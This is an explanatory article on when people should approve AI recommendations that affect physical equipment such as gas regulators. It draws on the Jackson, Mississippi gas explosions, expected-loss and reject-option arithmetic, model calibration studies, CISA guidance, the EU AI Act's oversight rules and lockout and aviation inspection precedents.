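# Human approval of AI recommendations that affect physical equipment, compared with low-stakes drafting

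## What changes when an AI recommendation reaches equipment

Human approval of AI recommendations means that a person accepts or rejects what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Most people know this practice from drafting, where the system produces text and a writer keeps or deletes it. Utilities, factories and pipeline companies also use AI to advise on physical work, where approving a recommendation can affect equipment. For example, an AI assistant at a gas utility might write, "Pressure at station 14 is normal; the visit can wait until Thursday." This hypothetical but typical station is a fenced enclosure where a regulator, a self-adjusting valve, lowers the pressure of gas from a large pipeline before the gas enters the pipes under a neighborhood. The assistant's sentence would be wrong if the pressure sensor had stuck at an old reading while the regulator was wearing out.

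### One sentence in four places

When the sentence appears in an email draft, the supervisor who asked for help with a weekly update reads it first and can delete it. No physical action follows from the draft itself, so the visit to station 14 stays on the schedule. Harm would need a further step, such as a colleague who takes the email as an instruction and cancels the visit. Otherwise, the error makes the supervisor look careless, and a second email corrects it.

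A maintenance record keeps the sentence for longer. Planners and technicians see it when they look up the station's history, perhaps months later, and scheduling software may count it as one more normal reading. It affects equipment through work orders, which specify the job, the equipment and the deadline for maintenance staff. An example is "Replace the regulator diaphragm at station 14 by Friday." After a run of normal entries, the same job may be scheduled for the next quarter. Weeks or months later, this could harm a technician who arrives expecting sound equipment, or the households that the station supplies.

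Field dispatch is the decision to send a crew to a site, including which crew, how soon and with what instructions. For example, a dispatcher might send crew 6 to station 14 this afternoon with a gas detector. If the AI assistant instead recommends leaving station 14 until Thursday, the dispatcher may see this among many other jobs, agree, and send the van elsewhere. If the recommendation is wrong, residents who have never heard of station 14 could be harmed at any time before Thursday, and nobody who relied on it will be at the station to notice the error.

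The sentence "pressure is normal" becomes a control command when software converts it into an instruction to the equipment. Station 14's sensor, controller and valve are operational technology, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Factory control systems and the card readers that unlock office doors also qualify. The controller at station 14 keeps pressure at a setpoint, or target value, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. If software raises the setpoint for a cold evening because the stuck sensor shows pressure below the limit, the valve could open within seconds and the pressure under the neighborhood could climb within minutes, perhaps before anyone sees the recommendation. Everyone with a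 gas appliance on that network would be at risk, as would any technician working on the pipes.

Engineered safeguards may still prevent the damage. An interlock is a device or logic that physically prevents an unsafe action or state, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. At station 14, it could be a separate valve that closes when the downstream pressure passes a limit, whatever the software has commanded. A safe state is the condition that equipment goes to when something fails or no decision arrives. For example, an elevator that loses power stops with its brakes on. Choosing a safe state is harder for a gas station, because a closed valve prevents overpressure but also cuts off heating to every home downstream, possibly in winter. An interlock of this kind may limit what a failing regulator can do, but someone still has to decide whether to send a crew.

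### What separates physical work from drafting

People have made errors much like the station 14 sentence without AI. *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US transportation accident investigator, covers two explosions in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2024. Weeks earlier, the gas company Atmos Energy had found underground leaks near both sites but classified them as nonhazardous, which meant it would not repair them immediately. As the clay soil kept shifting, service pipes pulled partly out of their couplings, and gas moved through the ground into the houses. The first explosion killed one person, injured another and destroyed a home. Three days later and about 0.7 miles away, a second explosion and fire destroyed two more homes. The NTSB identified the probable cause as Atmos's leak management program, which had left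 known leaks unrepaired for at least eight weeks. DeSoto County News reported in *NTSB* that the company had found the leak at the first home on November 17, 2023, 68 days before the explosion. The company had scheduled a separate leak, found on December 1, for repair within three years.

The most obvious difference from an email is how much harm an error can do. The worst possible harm depends on what the equipment holds, such as gas under pressure or a lethal voltage, and not on how the recommendation is worded. "The visit can wait" sounds as mild in a dispatch queue as in a draft, even though being wrong could be far more dangerous.

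A utility can reverse a deferral only until the gas ignites, and nobody knows that date in advance. Atmos could have repaired either leak on any day of those eight weeks. Because the utility can send the crew on Wednesday instead of Thursday, a deferral can look like a low-commitment choice each time someone reviews it, but it can still end in a loss that cannot be undone.

When a recommendation affects equipment, people may also notice an error too late. A reader can often spot a wrong statement in a draft immediately, because the whole product is on the screen. In Jackson, the NTSB found that the leaks became hazardous between the surveys and the repairs, so Atmos's original classification may have been defensible at the time. A recommendation to wait is a forecast about a fault that can develop out of sight over weeks, and even a careful approver can check only the evidence available at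 the time. This is presumably why the investigators recommended weekly monitoring of such leaks in adverse soil, in addition to better training for technicians. Errors in control commands can instead develop too quickly for people to catch. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

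An AI recommendation that reaches equipment can also affect people who never saw it, whereas the recipient of a bad email usually knows it exists and can object. NTSB's *Unrepaired Leaks Led to Natural Gas Pipeline Explosions in Mississippi* (2026) reports that several Jackson residents smelled gas before the explosions but did not contact the company. The smell was evidence against the "nonhazardous" label, but the residents had no clear instructions on what to do about it. The investigators' remedies included gas alarms in homes and requiring technicians to warn people near an unrepaired leak that the danger can change. A dispatcher's approval provides neither protection, because the dispatcher represents the utility and the residents bear the risk.

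The last feature is that the same error can recur at many sites. Atmos made the same misjudgment at two sites within a mile of each other, under the same procedures and in the same kind of soil. Written procedures already spread errors this way, and a shared AI model could spread them further. Ten dispatchers will tend to make somewhat different mistakes about ten stations, but a model that misreads a stuck sensor as normal pressure is likely to do so wherever that type of sensor sticks, and a utility may have hundreds of them. Drafting tools also repeat errors, but the same wrong figure in a thousand emails does less harm than one explosion.

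These features describe how people use an output, so they do not neatly divide AI systems into safe and dangerous ones. A draft evacuation procedure that a plant will follow next year can have all five. The email about station 14 becomes a dispatch decision once a colleague acts on it.

### How far the AI sits from the equipment

The Purdue Model is a standard way to sort an industrial company's devices and networks by their distance from the physical process, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners used it to organize established and potential uses of AI. The table follows their levels and adds what each might contain at the gas utility.

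| Purdue level | At the gas utility | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Station 14's pressure sensor and valve | Mainly a source of data for training predictive models or spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that holds the setpoint | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The screens where operators watch the station | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
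| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of readings from the company's stations | Predictive models that estimate maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, planning and company-wide analysis | Language models and AI agents that support workflows; analysis of combined business and equipment data |

Predictive machine learning, which estimates a quantity or category from past data, is typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which produce text in response to a request, are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the company has exported from its equipment networks. AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, also appear at the upper levels. The assistant that wrote the station 14 sentence would most likely run on the business networks of levels 4 and 5, the levels farthest from the valve.

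Keeping the business network apart from the controllers makes it hard for a language model to change a setpoint, but it does not protect the dispatch decision. The assistant's recommendation goes to a dispatcher, who tells the crew not to visit the station, and none of this requires a connection to the controllers. A language model with no link to any valve can therefore still determine how long a faulty one goes without inspection. The Purdue levels describe technical reach, so they are a poor guide to the consequences of advice that people carry out.

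### What AI does in maintenance and dispatch in 2026

Electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told the trade publication that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which information an AI system had used and why it had acted as it did. After an accident at station 14, the utility might therefore not know whether the assistant had used the stuck sensor's reading, an old inspection report or no data.

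In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to require the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first filings due within 60 days. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the companies use AI in inspections, outage management and customer service, and they must now disclose whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, described the outage work as modeling. A model of where the power is out can influence where crews go first, but a person still dispatches them. The commission's staff regard the utilities' growing dependence on AI as a new source of risk to critical infrastructure, a concern that Walton (2026) also reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*.

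*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 cases from 14 sectors, gathered for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The cases include inspection and failure monitoring, the control of vehicles, robots and process equipment, and language models that help to write risk assessments. One firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90 percent accuracy, but its managers still review the documents, and the firm keeps the model out of high-risk operations. Many of the cases come from a survey that circulated mainly on LinkedIn between August and November 2024, so the survey is better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

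A fictional assessment that CISA and its partners wrote for an industrial generator shows what companies hope to gain from predictive maintenance. The system should detect failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 percent and cut maintenance costs by 15 percent. The only risk the assessment lists for poor predictions is replacing equipment too early, which is the cheaper of the two possible errors. The other is rating a failing generator as healthy, the same error as at station 14.

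In manufacturing, AI maintenance recommendations can now feed directly into the software that issues work orders. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises companies to begin with draft work orders and to keep the approval status visible before they release any work. The draft stage is an approval gate, a point where an AI system's proposed action waits until a person accepts or rejects it.

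### Who has to act, and three views of approval

With a human in the loop, an action happens only after a person approves it. If the assistant proposes moving the station 14 visit to Thursday, the visit keeps its original date unless the dispatcher agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the software moves the visit and the dispatcher can move it back. If the dispatcher is busy and does nothing, the crew goes on the original date under the first arrangement but waits until Thursday under the second.

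There are three competing views on how much human approval physical work needs. The first is that a person should approve every safety-relevant action, and the 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners lends support to this position. The second is that the level of approval should depend on the action's consequences, so that an order to repaint the fence at station 14 needs less approval than a change to the station's setpoint. The third is to rely mainly on engineered limits and automatic checks, because an interlock does not depend on the approver's attention.

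## Why the same error rate can be acceptable in an email and not in a dispatch

Suppose the AI assistant at the gas utility gets 2 percent of its recommendations wrong, both in emails and in the dispatch queue. Checking recommendations costs money, so the utility has to decide which ones are worth a person's time. Supporters of all three views of approval can accept the same arithmetic for making that decision, but they disagree about which numbers to use and how much danger is acceptable after the checks.

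### The expected-loss rule

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 2 percent chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $2. The rule for review uses seven quantities. The figures in the table are illustrative and leave out delay and wrongful rejections for now.

| Symbol | Meaning | Email draft | Field dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a recommendation is wrong | 2% | 2% |
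| L | Loss if someone acts on a wrong recommendation | $20 | $50,000 |
| c | Catch rate: the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops | 100% | 90% or 14% |
| r | Cost of one review | $1 | $15 |
| d | Cost of the delay that the review causes | $0 | $0 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer rejects a correct recommendation | 0% | 0% |
| G | Loss from rejecting a correct recommendation | not needed | not needed |

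Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the utility pays r + d every time, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, p(1 − c)L, and loses (1 − p)fG on correct recommendations that the reviewer turns down. Review is the cheaper choice when

**pcL > r + d + (1 − p)fG**

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. The remaining loss is p(1 − c)L.

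For the email, pL is 2 percent of $20, or $0.40, so a $1 review costs more than it saves even if the reviewer catches every error. For the dispatch decision, pL is $1,000. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors prevents $900 of that and leaves $100, while one who catches only 14 percent prevents $140 and leaves $860. Both reviews are well worth their $15 cost, as would be any review that caught more than 1.5 percent of errors.

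When L is large, whether the review pays for itself is a very weak test. The reviewer who catches 14 percent of errors saves nine times what the reviews cost. But out of 1,000 dispatch recommendations, 20 would be wrong and about 17 of those would still go ahead, compared with two under the better reviewer.

The omitted terms can change the result. Rejecting a correct "the visit can wait" sends a crew for nothing. If that costs $300 and the reviewer does it 5 percent of the time, the extra cost is $14.70 per recommendation, which nearly doubles the cost of the review. The utility could also ignore the assistant and visit every time, at an expected cost of $294 in wasted trips. Reviews, missed errors and needless trips together cost about $890 with the reviewer who catches 14 percent of errors, and about $130 with the one who catches 90 percent. With weak review, then, the utility would be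 better off without the assistant's advice, at least if it has crews to spare.

An error rate of 2 percent is plausible for this kind of judgment. After the Jackson explosions, Atmos re-examined 228 leaks that it had put in its lowest grade, which is for leaks it expects to stay harmless. The NTSB reports that five of them, about 2 percent, met the criteria for immediate repair, and another 29 met those for the middle grade. Some had presumably worsened since the first inspection, but the danger to people living above a leak is much the same whether it was misgraded or worsened later.

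A utility can also review only a share of the recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this choice for AI agents whose unreviewed errors feed into later actions. If a is the share of actions without review, h the expected harm from one such action (pL in the rule above) and β how strongly errors spread, the expected cost per action is r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). When errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h exceeds r and nothing otherwise. When they do, reviewing some actions lowers the expected cost even for low-stakes work. The paper's optimum is to check roughly a fifth of actions when harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80 percent.

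For the $20 email with β set at 1, the formula gives a review rate of 25%. This saves 2.5 cents per email compared with checking none, so a utility could reasonably check none. For the dispatch decision, h is far above r and the formula gives a review rate of 100%. The formula also assigns no loss to reviewed actions, which assumes a perfect reviewer. It can therefore help a utility decide how many recommendations to review, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

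### Why an average is not enough for injury and death

The $50,000 in the example could be a repair bill that follows every wrong deferral, or it could reflect a 1 in 200 chance of an explosion that costs $10 million. The expected loss is the same, but a utility can budget for repair bills, whereas an explosion could kill someone, and money can't make up for that.

Safety regulators set limits on how often a death may occur, whatever the benefits of the activity. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It sets a ceiling because pure cost-benefit tests "do not impose an upper bound on risk."

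To compare station 14 with these limits, suppose the assistant recommends deferring a visit there 12 times a year, 1 in 200 wrong deferrals leads to an explosion, and 1 in 5 explosions kills a particular person in the nearest house. Each wrong deferral then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing that person.

| Catch rate | Expected loss left per recommendation | Yearly risk of death for the nearest resident | Region in HSE's framework |
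|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | 1 in 4,200 | Unacceptable |
| 14% | $860 | 1 in 4,800 | Unacceptable |
| 90% | $100 | 1 in 42,000 | Tolerable, if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| 99.6% | $4 | 1 in 1 million | Borderline broadly acceptable |

A reviewer who catches 14 percent of errors passes the expected-loss test but fails this one, because on these figures the reviewer must catch at least 58 percent to get under the limit for the public. Reaching 1 in a million by review alone would require catching 99.6 percent of errors, so in practice other protection layers, such as the separate shut-off valve, would have to provide much of the reduction.

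Between the two limits, cost matters again, but the test deliberately favours safety. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, which covered major chemical hazards, a company had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested factor of up to 10 for risks close to the upper limit. Above that limit, the company had to act almost regardless of cost. If a utility applied the factor of 10 to a review that prevents $140 of expected harm, it could reject the review as too expensive only if it cost more than $1,400.

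These limits are guidelines, and HSE says that they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas use in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. But a low national average can hide a high risk to a few households. HSE still enforced gas safety firmly, partly because unscrupulous landlords were skipping cheap checks and endangering their tenants.

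The expected-loss rule also depends on whose losses L includes. A utility that counted only its own repair bills and fines would do too little review, because it would ignore the losses its neighbors bear. Two of the Jackson residents who had smelled gas did not have gas service at home. The owner of the first house to explode reported the smell nine weeks before the explosion. According to the NTSB, the Atmos technician told him that he was "safe," and he believed him. None of these residents had a say in how much checking was worth paying for.

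### When one error occurs everywhere at once

The average also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or together. If 100 stations each have a 2 percent chance of a wrong deferral, two will go wrong on average, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more stations go wrong is below 1 in 20,000. But if all 100 depend on one model, and a flaw in it affects them all, there could instead be a 2 percent chance that every station goes wrong together, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is still $100,000, but a utility with enough crews for two emergencies would be overwhelmed by 100.

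Driverless taxis have shown how a fault can extend across a fleet. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles to correct their software after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The company can correct every copy of shared software at once, which nobody can do with 100 dispatchers, but the second recall suggests that the first correction may not have been complete.

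A single event that affects many machines can also overload the reviewers. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, and so many sent requests for human confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Having a second AI model check the first helps less than the second model's accuracy would suggest, because the benefit depends on how often the second is right when the first is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when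 different companies had built them.

Adding more copies of one model helps very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of ten copies of a small open model. N copies are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the correlation, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2. These were small models choosing between true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not carry over to maintenance.

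*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That measure probably overstates the problem, because any two cautious forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

So far, p has been the same for every recommendation. But some recommendations are much more doubtful than others, and a utility could save effort by sending only those to the dispatcher. The classic version is the reject rule in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which he developed for machines that recognize patterns such as printed characters. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in more recent terms, saying that the machine should abstain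 when the expected loss from answering a given case exceeds the loss from abstaining.

If review by a perfect reviewer costs r and an error costs L, the machine should send a recommendation for review whenever its chance of error exceeds r/L. For the email, the threshold is $1/$20, or 5 percent, so a person should review the draft when the assistant is less than 95 percent sure. For the dispatch, it is $15/$50,000, or 0.03 percent, so the assistant should proceed alone only when it is at least 99.97 percent sure. A company-wide rule to review anything below 95 percent would suit the emails but would be reckless for dispatches, because crews could be sent out on unreviewed recommendations with up to a 5 percent chance of error.

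Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes over is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Work on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system learns to compare its own expected loss with the expert's, allowing for the expert's mistakes, and hands over only the cases where the expert is likely to do better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also accounts for the expert's fee. It applies the expected-loss rule to each case, so consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee.

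At station 14, a dispatcher who sees the same stuck reading as the assistant will probably make the same mistake, so deferring to that dispatcher gains little, however unsure the assistant is. A technician with a gas detector costs more but has evidence that the assistant lacks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the method so that the system chooses both the expert and any additional information to buy for that expert. An expert who would be the wrong choice unaided can become the best one if the information is cheap and useful enough. The utility might, for example, pay for a second pressure reading before asking the dispatcher.

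### Whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong

All these methods need a reliable estimate of the chance of error in each case. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that it is right in 90 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error because it lets mistakes through without giving the dispatcher a chance to catch them, while underconfidence wastes the dispatcher's time.

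Language models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability that each answer was right. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that states 90 percent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent gives an average of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer.

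Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25 percent or above 80 percent. This result is worrying because a company might choose a small, cheap model like this one to route thousands of maintenance recommendations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that very small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, also do badly, stating near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time whether or not they are right.

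The companies have since released stronger models, and in most model families in *ConfidenceBench* the larger model scored better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better method, which reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the model and steers the stated confidence to match it. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Engineers can also correct the stated confidence after the model gives it, using a set of cases with known answers.

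Such corrections depend on new cases resembling the old ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is only more text, learned from how people express confidence, and that even informative self-assessments become less reliable when conditions change. The paper argues for a rival type of model, but this objection fits station 14 well. A sensor stuck at a normal value produces a clean, steady signal. The assistant may be right that such a signal nearly always means normal pressure, and so report high confidence even when the sensor is stuck and the pressure is abnormal.

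The dispatch threshold is also much harder to verify than the email threshold. At 99.97 percent, a calibrated assistant would make about three errors in 10,000 recommendations. The utility would need tens of thousands of recommendations with known outcomes to distinguish that from an error rate twice as high, and it probably has far fewer. At the email threshold of 95 percent, a few hundred emails would already contain a fair number of errors.

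Confidence is therefore most useful for sorting work where an error costs tens or hundreds of dollars. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, taking only time into account. For future work, it suggests that high-stakes actions might have mandatory checkpoints regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. The arithmetic for deferrals at station 14 supports nearly the same rule, because hardly any recommendation could justify the confidence needed to skip review.

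## The case for a person approving every safety-relevant action

Supporters of universal approval would want a dispatcher to decide about station 14 even if the AI assistant's error rate fell far below 2 percent. They think someone who understands the site and answers for the result should decide before a crew stands down or a valve moves. They mostly don't apply this requirement to drafting, because the person who sends an email has usually read it and already takes responsibility for it.

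Safety-relevant actions have to include decisions to wait. The explosions in Jackson followed repairs that Atmos had put off, and a rule that covered only commands to equipment would not have covered those delays. To be consistent, this view must require approval before anyone defers a visit, lowers a leak's grade or closes a work order, as well as before software changes a setpoint.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

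The clearest official support for this view is the guidance that CISA and Australia's cyber security agency published with seven partners from six countries on December 3, 2025. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They explain that these models can produce plausible but false information, which could lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions.

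This advice still allows a language model to inform a decision. The assistant could suggest leaving station 14 until Thursday, as long as the dispatcher decides. In practice, this may differ little from letting the assistant decide if the dispatcher accepts nearly everything it suggests.

The agencies treat passive and active systems differently. A passive system only makes recommendations, which a company can put through its existing change management, the process for proposing, assessing, approving and recording changes to a plant. A suggestion to raise station 14's setpoint would then get the same scrutiny as an engineer's proposal. An active system influences the controls directly. The agencies advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. Where AI updates the control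 logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to decide when a person steps in. At station 14, for example, software might adjust the pressure within a narrow range but wait for a person whenever a second gauge disagreed with the first.

The agencies' guidance stops short of recommending approval for every action. It would "limit" active control rather than ban it, and a threshold that brings in a person only for unusual cases is closer to graded approval. The agencies also want failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, which supporters of engineered limits would welcome. The guidance is also voluntary, so a utility could ignore all of it without breaking any rule.

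The principle behind the advice gives more support to universal approval. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Supporters argue that if people are responsible for the outcome, they should also make the decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight rules cover fewer systems than the guidance and do not require a person to approve each action. The rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act includes these components because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale (Recital 55).

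In July 2026 the EU amended its definition of a safety component. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the old definition was unclear and could have classified more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. They also let the provider determine a system's intended purpose. A company that sold the station 14 assistant as a scheduling aid could therefore argue that the assistant had no safety function, but the company would still have to consider what happens when the assistant fails.

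According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines count an infrastructure system as high-risk only if a government has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and unregulated at a smaller one. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompanies the draft guidelines.

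| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warnings of likely outages to a grid control center | No | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
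| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | It does not control safety functions, and independent safety systems keep working |

By this reasoning, the station 14 assistant would probably not be high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the danger. An independent shut-off valve can protect a neighborhood from excessive pressure, but not from a slow underground leak like those in Jackson. The Commission notes that a false outage warning would not cause an outage, but its example does not address a false all-clear, which is the error at station 14. McCann FitzGerald also reports that the draft treats detecting some maintenance needs as a safety function, if neglecting them could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. That seems to include a worn regulator. The guidelines are a draft, so the Commission could still draw the line elsewhere.

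For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

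A human on the loop could have all of these abilities, since none of them requires the system to wait for a person. The Act requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have required approval for gas and electricity too, but they instead asked for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

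Lawmakers also gave human oversight a supporting role in the EU AI Act. Article 14 directs it especially at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among those requirements. Supporters of universal approval can cite the Act for the principle that a competent person must have the power to refuse, but they need other arguments for making the system wait for approval before every safety-relevant action.

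Utilities also have time before any of this applies to them. The rules for infrastructure were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By that month, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. McCann FitzGerald adds that infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private European utility could therefore install a high-risk system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14.

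### Locks, inspections and permits

Safety rules required personal approval for dangerous work long before AI. One example is *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule for servicing machines from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Before climbing into an industrial mixer to clear a jam, a technician must shut it down, disconnect its power, fasten a personal lock to the disconnect switch, release any stored energy and verify that the machine has no power left. The rule requires a device that physically blocks the energy, so a push button or selector switch does not count, and neither would a "stop" command on an AI system's screen.

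Only the worker who applied the lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may take it off under a documented procedure, but must first verify that the worker is not on site and make all reasonable efforts to reach them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before resuming work there. When a crew services a machine together, each member adds a personal lock to a shared device, so the power stays off until the last person has finished.

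OSHA also allows warning tags in some circumstances, but requires employers to teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". An approval button in dispatch software works somewhat like a lock if the work order cannot change until the dispatcher accepts, but it is only a tag if another program or a hurried colleague can change the order without that approval.

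Lockout is a strong precedent for giving someone a veto, but a weaker one for giving it to a dispatcher. The person who holds the key is also the person the machine could crush, so they have a strong reason to check. The dispatcher at the gas utility sits miles from station 14, and the residents who would be hurt have no veto. The lockout rule is also narrower than a requirement that a person approve every safety-relevant action, since it covers servicing and maintenance rather than normal production and exempts power plants and grids under the exclusive control of electric utilities.

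US rules require a second person to inspect airline maintenance that could endanger an aircraft if done badly. The eCFR's *Required inspection personnel*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, bars anyone from inspecting their own work. The inspector must be properly trained, qualified and authorized, and must work under the control of an inspection unit. Airlines must also write procedures to protect inspectors' decisions, according to J. J. Keller's *Subpart J Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*.

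An aircraft inspector examines the part itself, but a dispatcher approving the assistant's recommendation may see only the assistant's summary of a reading from a stuck sensor. In that case, the dispatcher's approval is less independent than the inspector's, even though the dispatcher did not write the recommendation. To match the aviation rule, the dispatcher would need some evidence that did not pass through the assistant.

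A permit to work serves a similar purpose in refineries and chemical plants. It is a written authorization for one dangerous job, such as welding near a fuel line. The issuer specifies the equipment, the hazards, the precautions and a time limit, and the crew leader signs to accept them. Operators may restart the equipment only after the job ends and the crew leader signs to hand it back.

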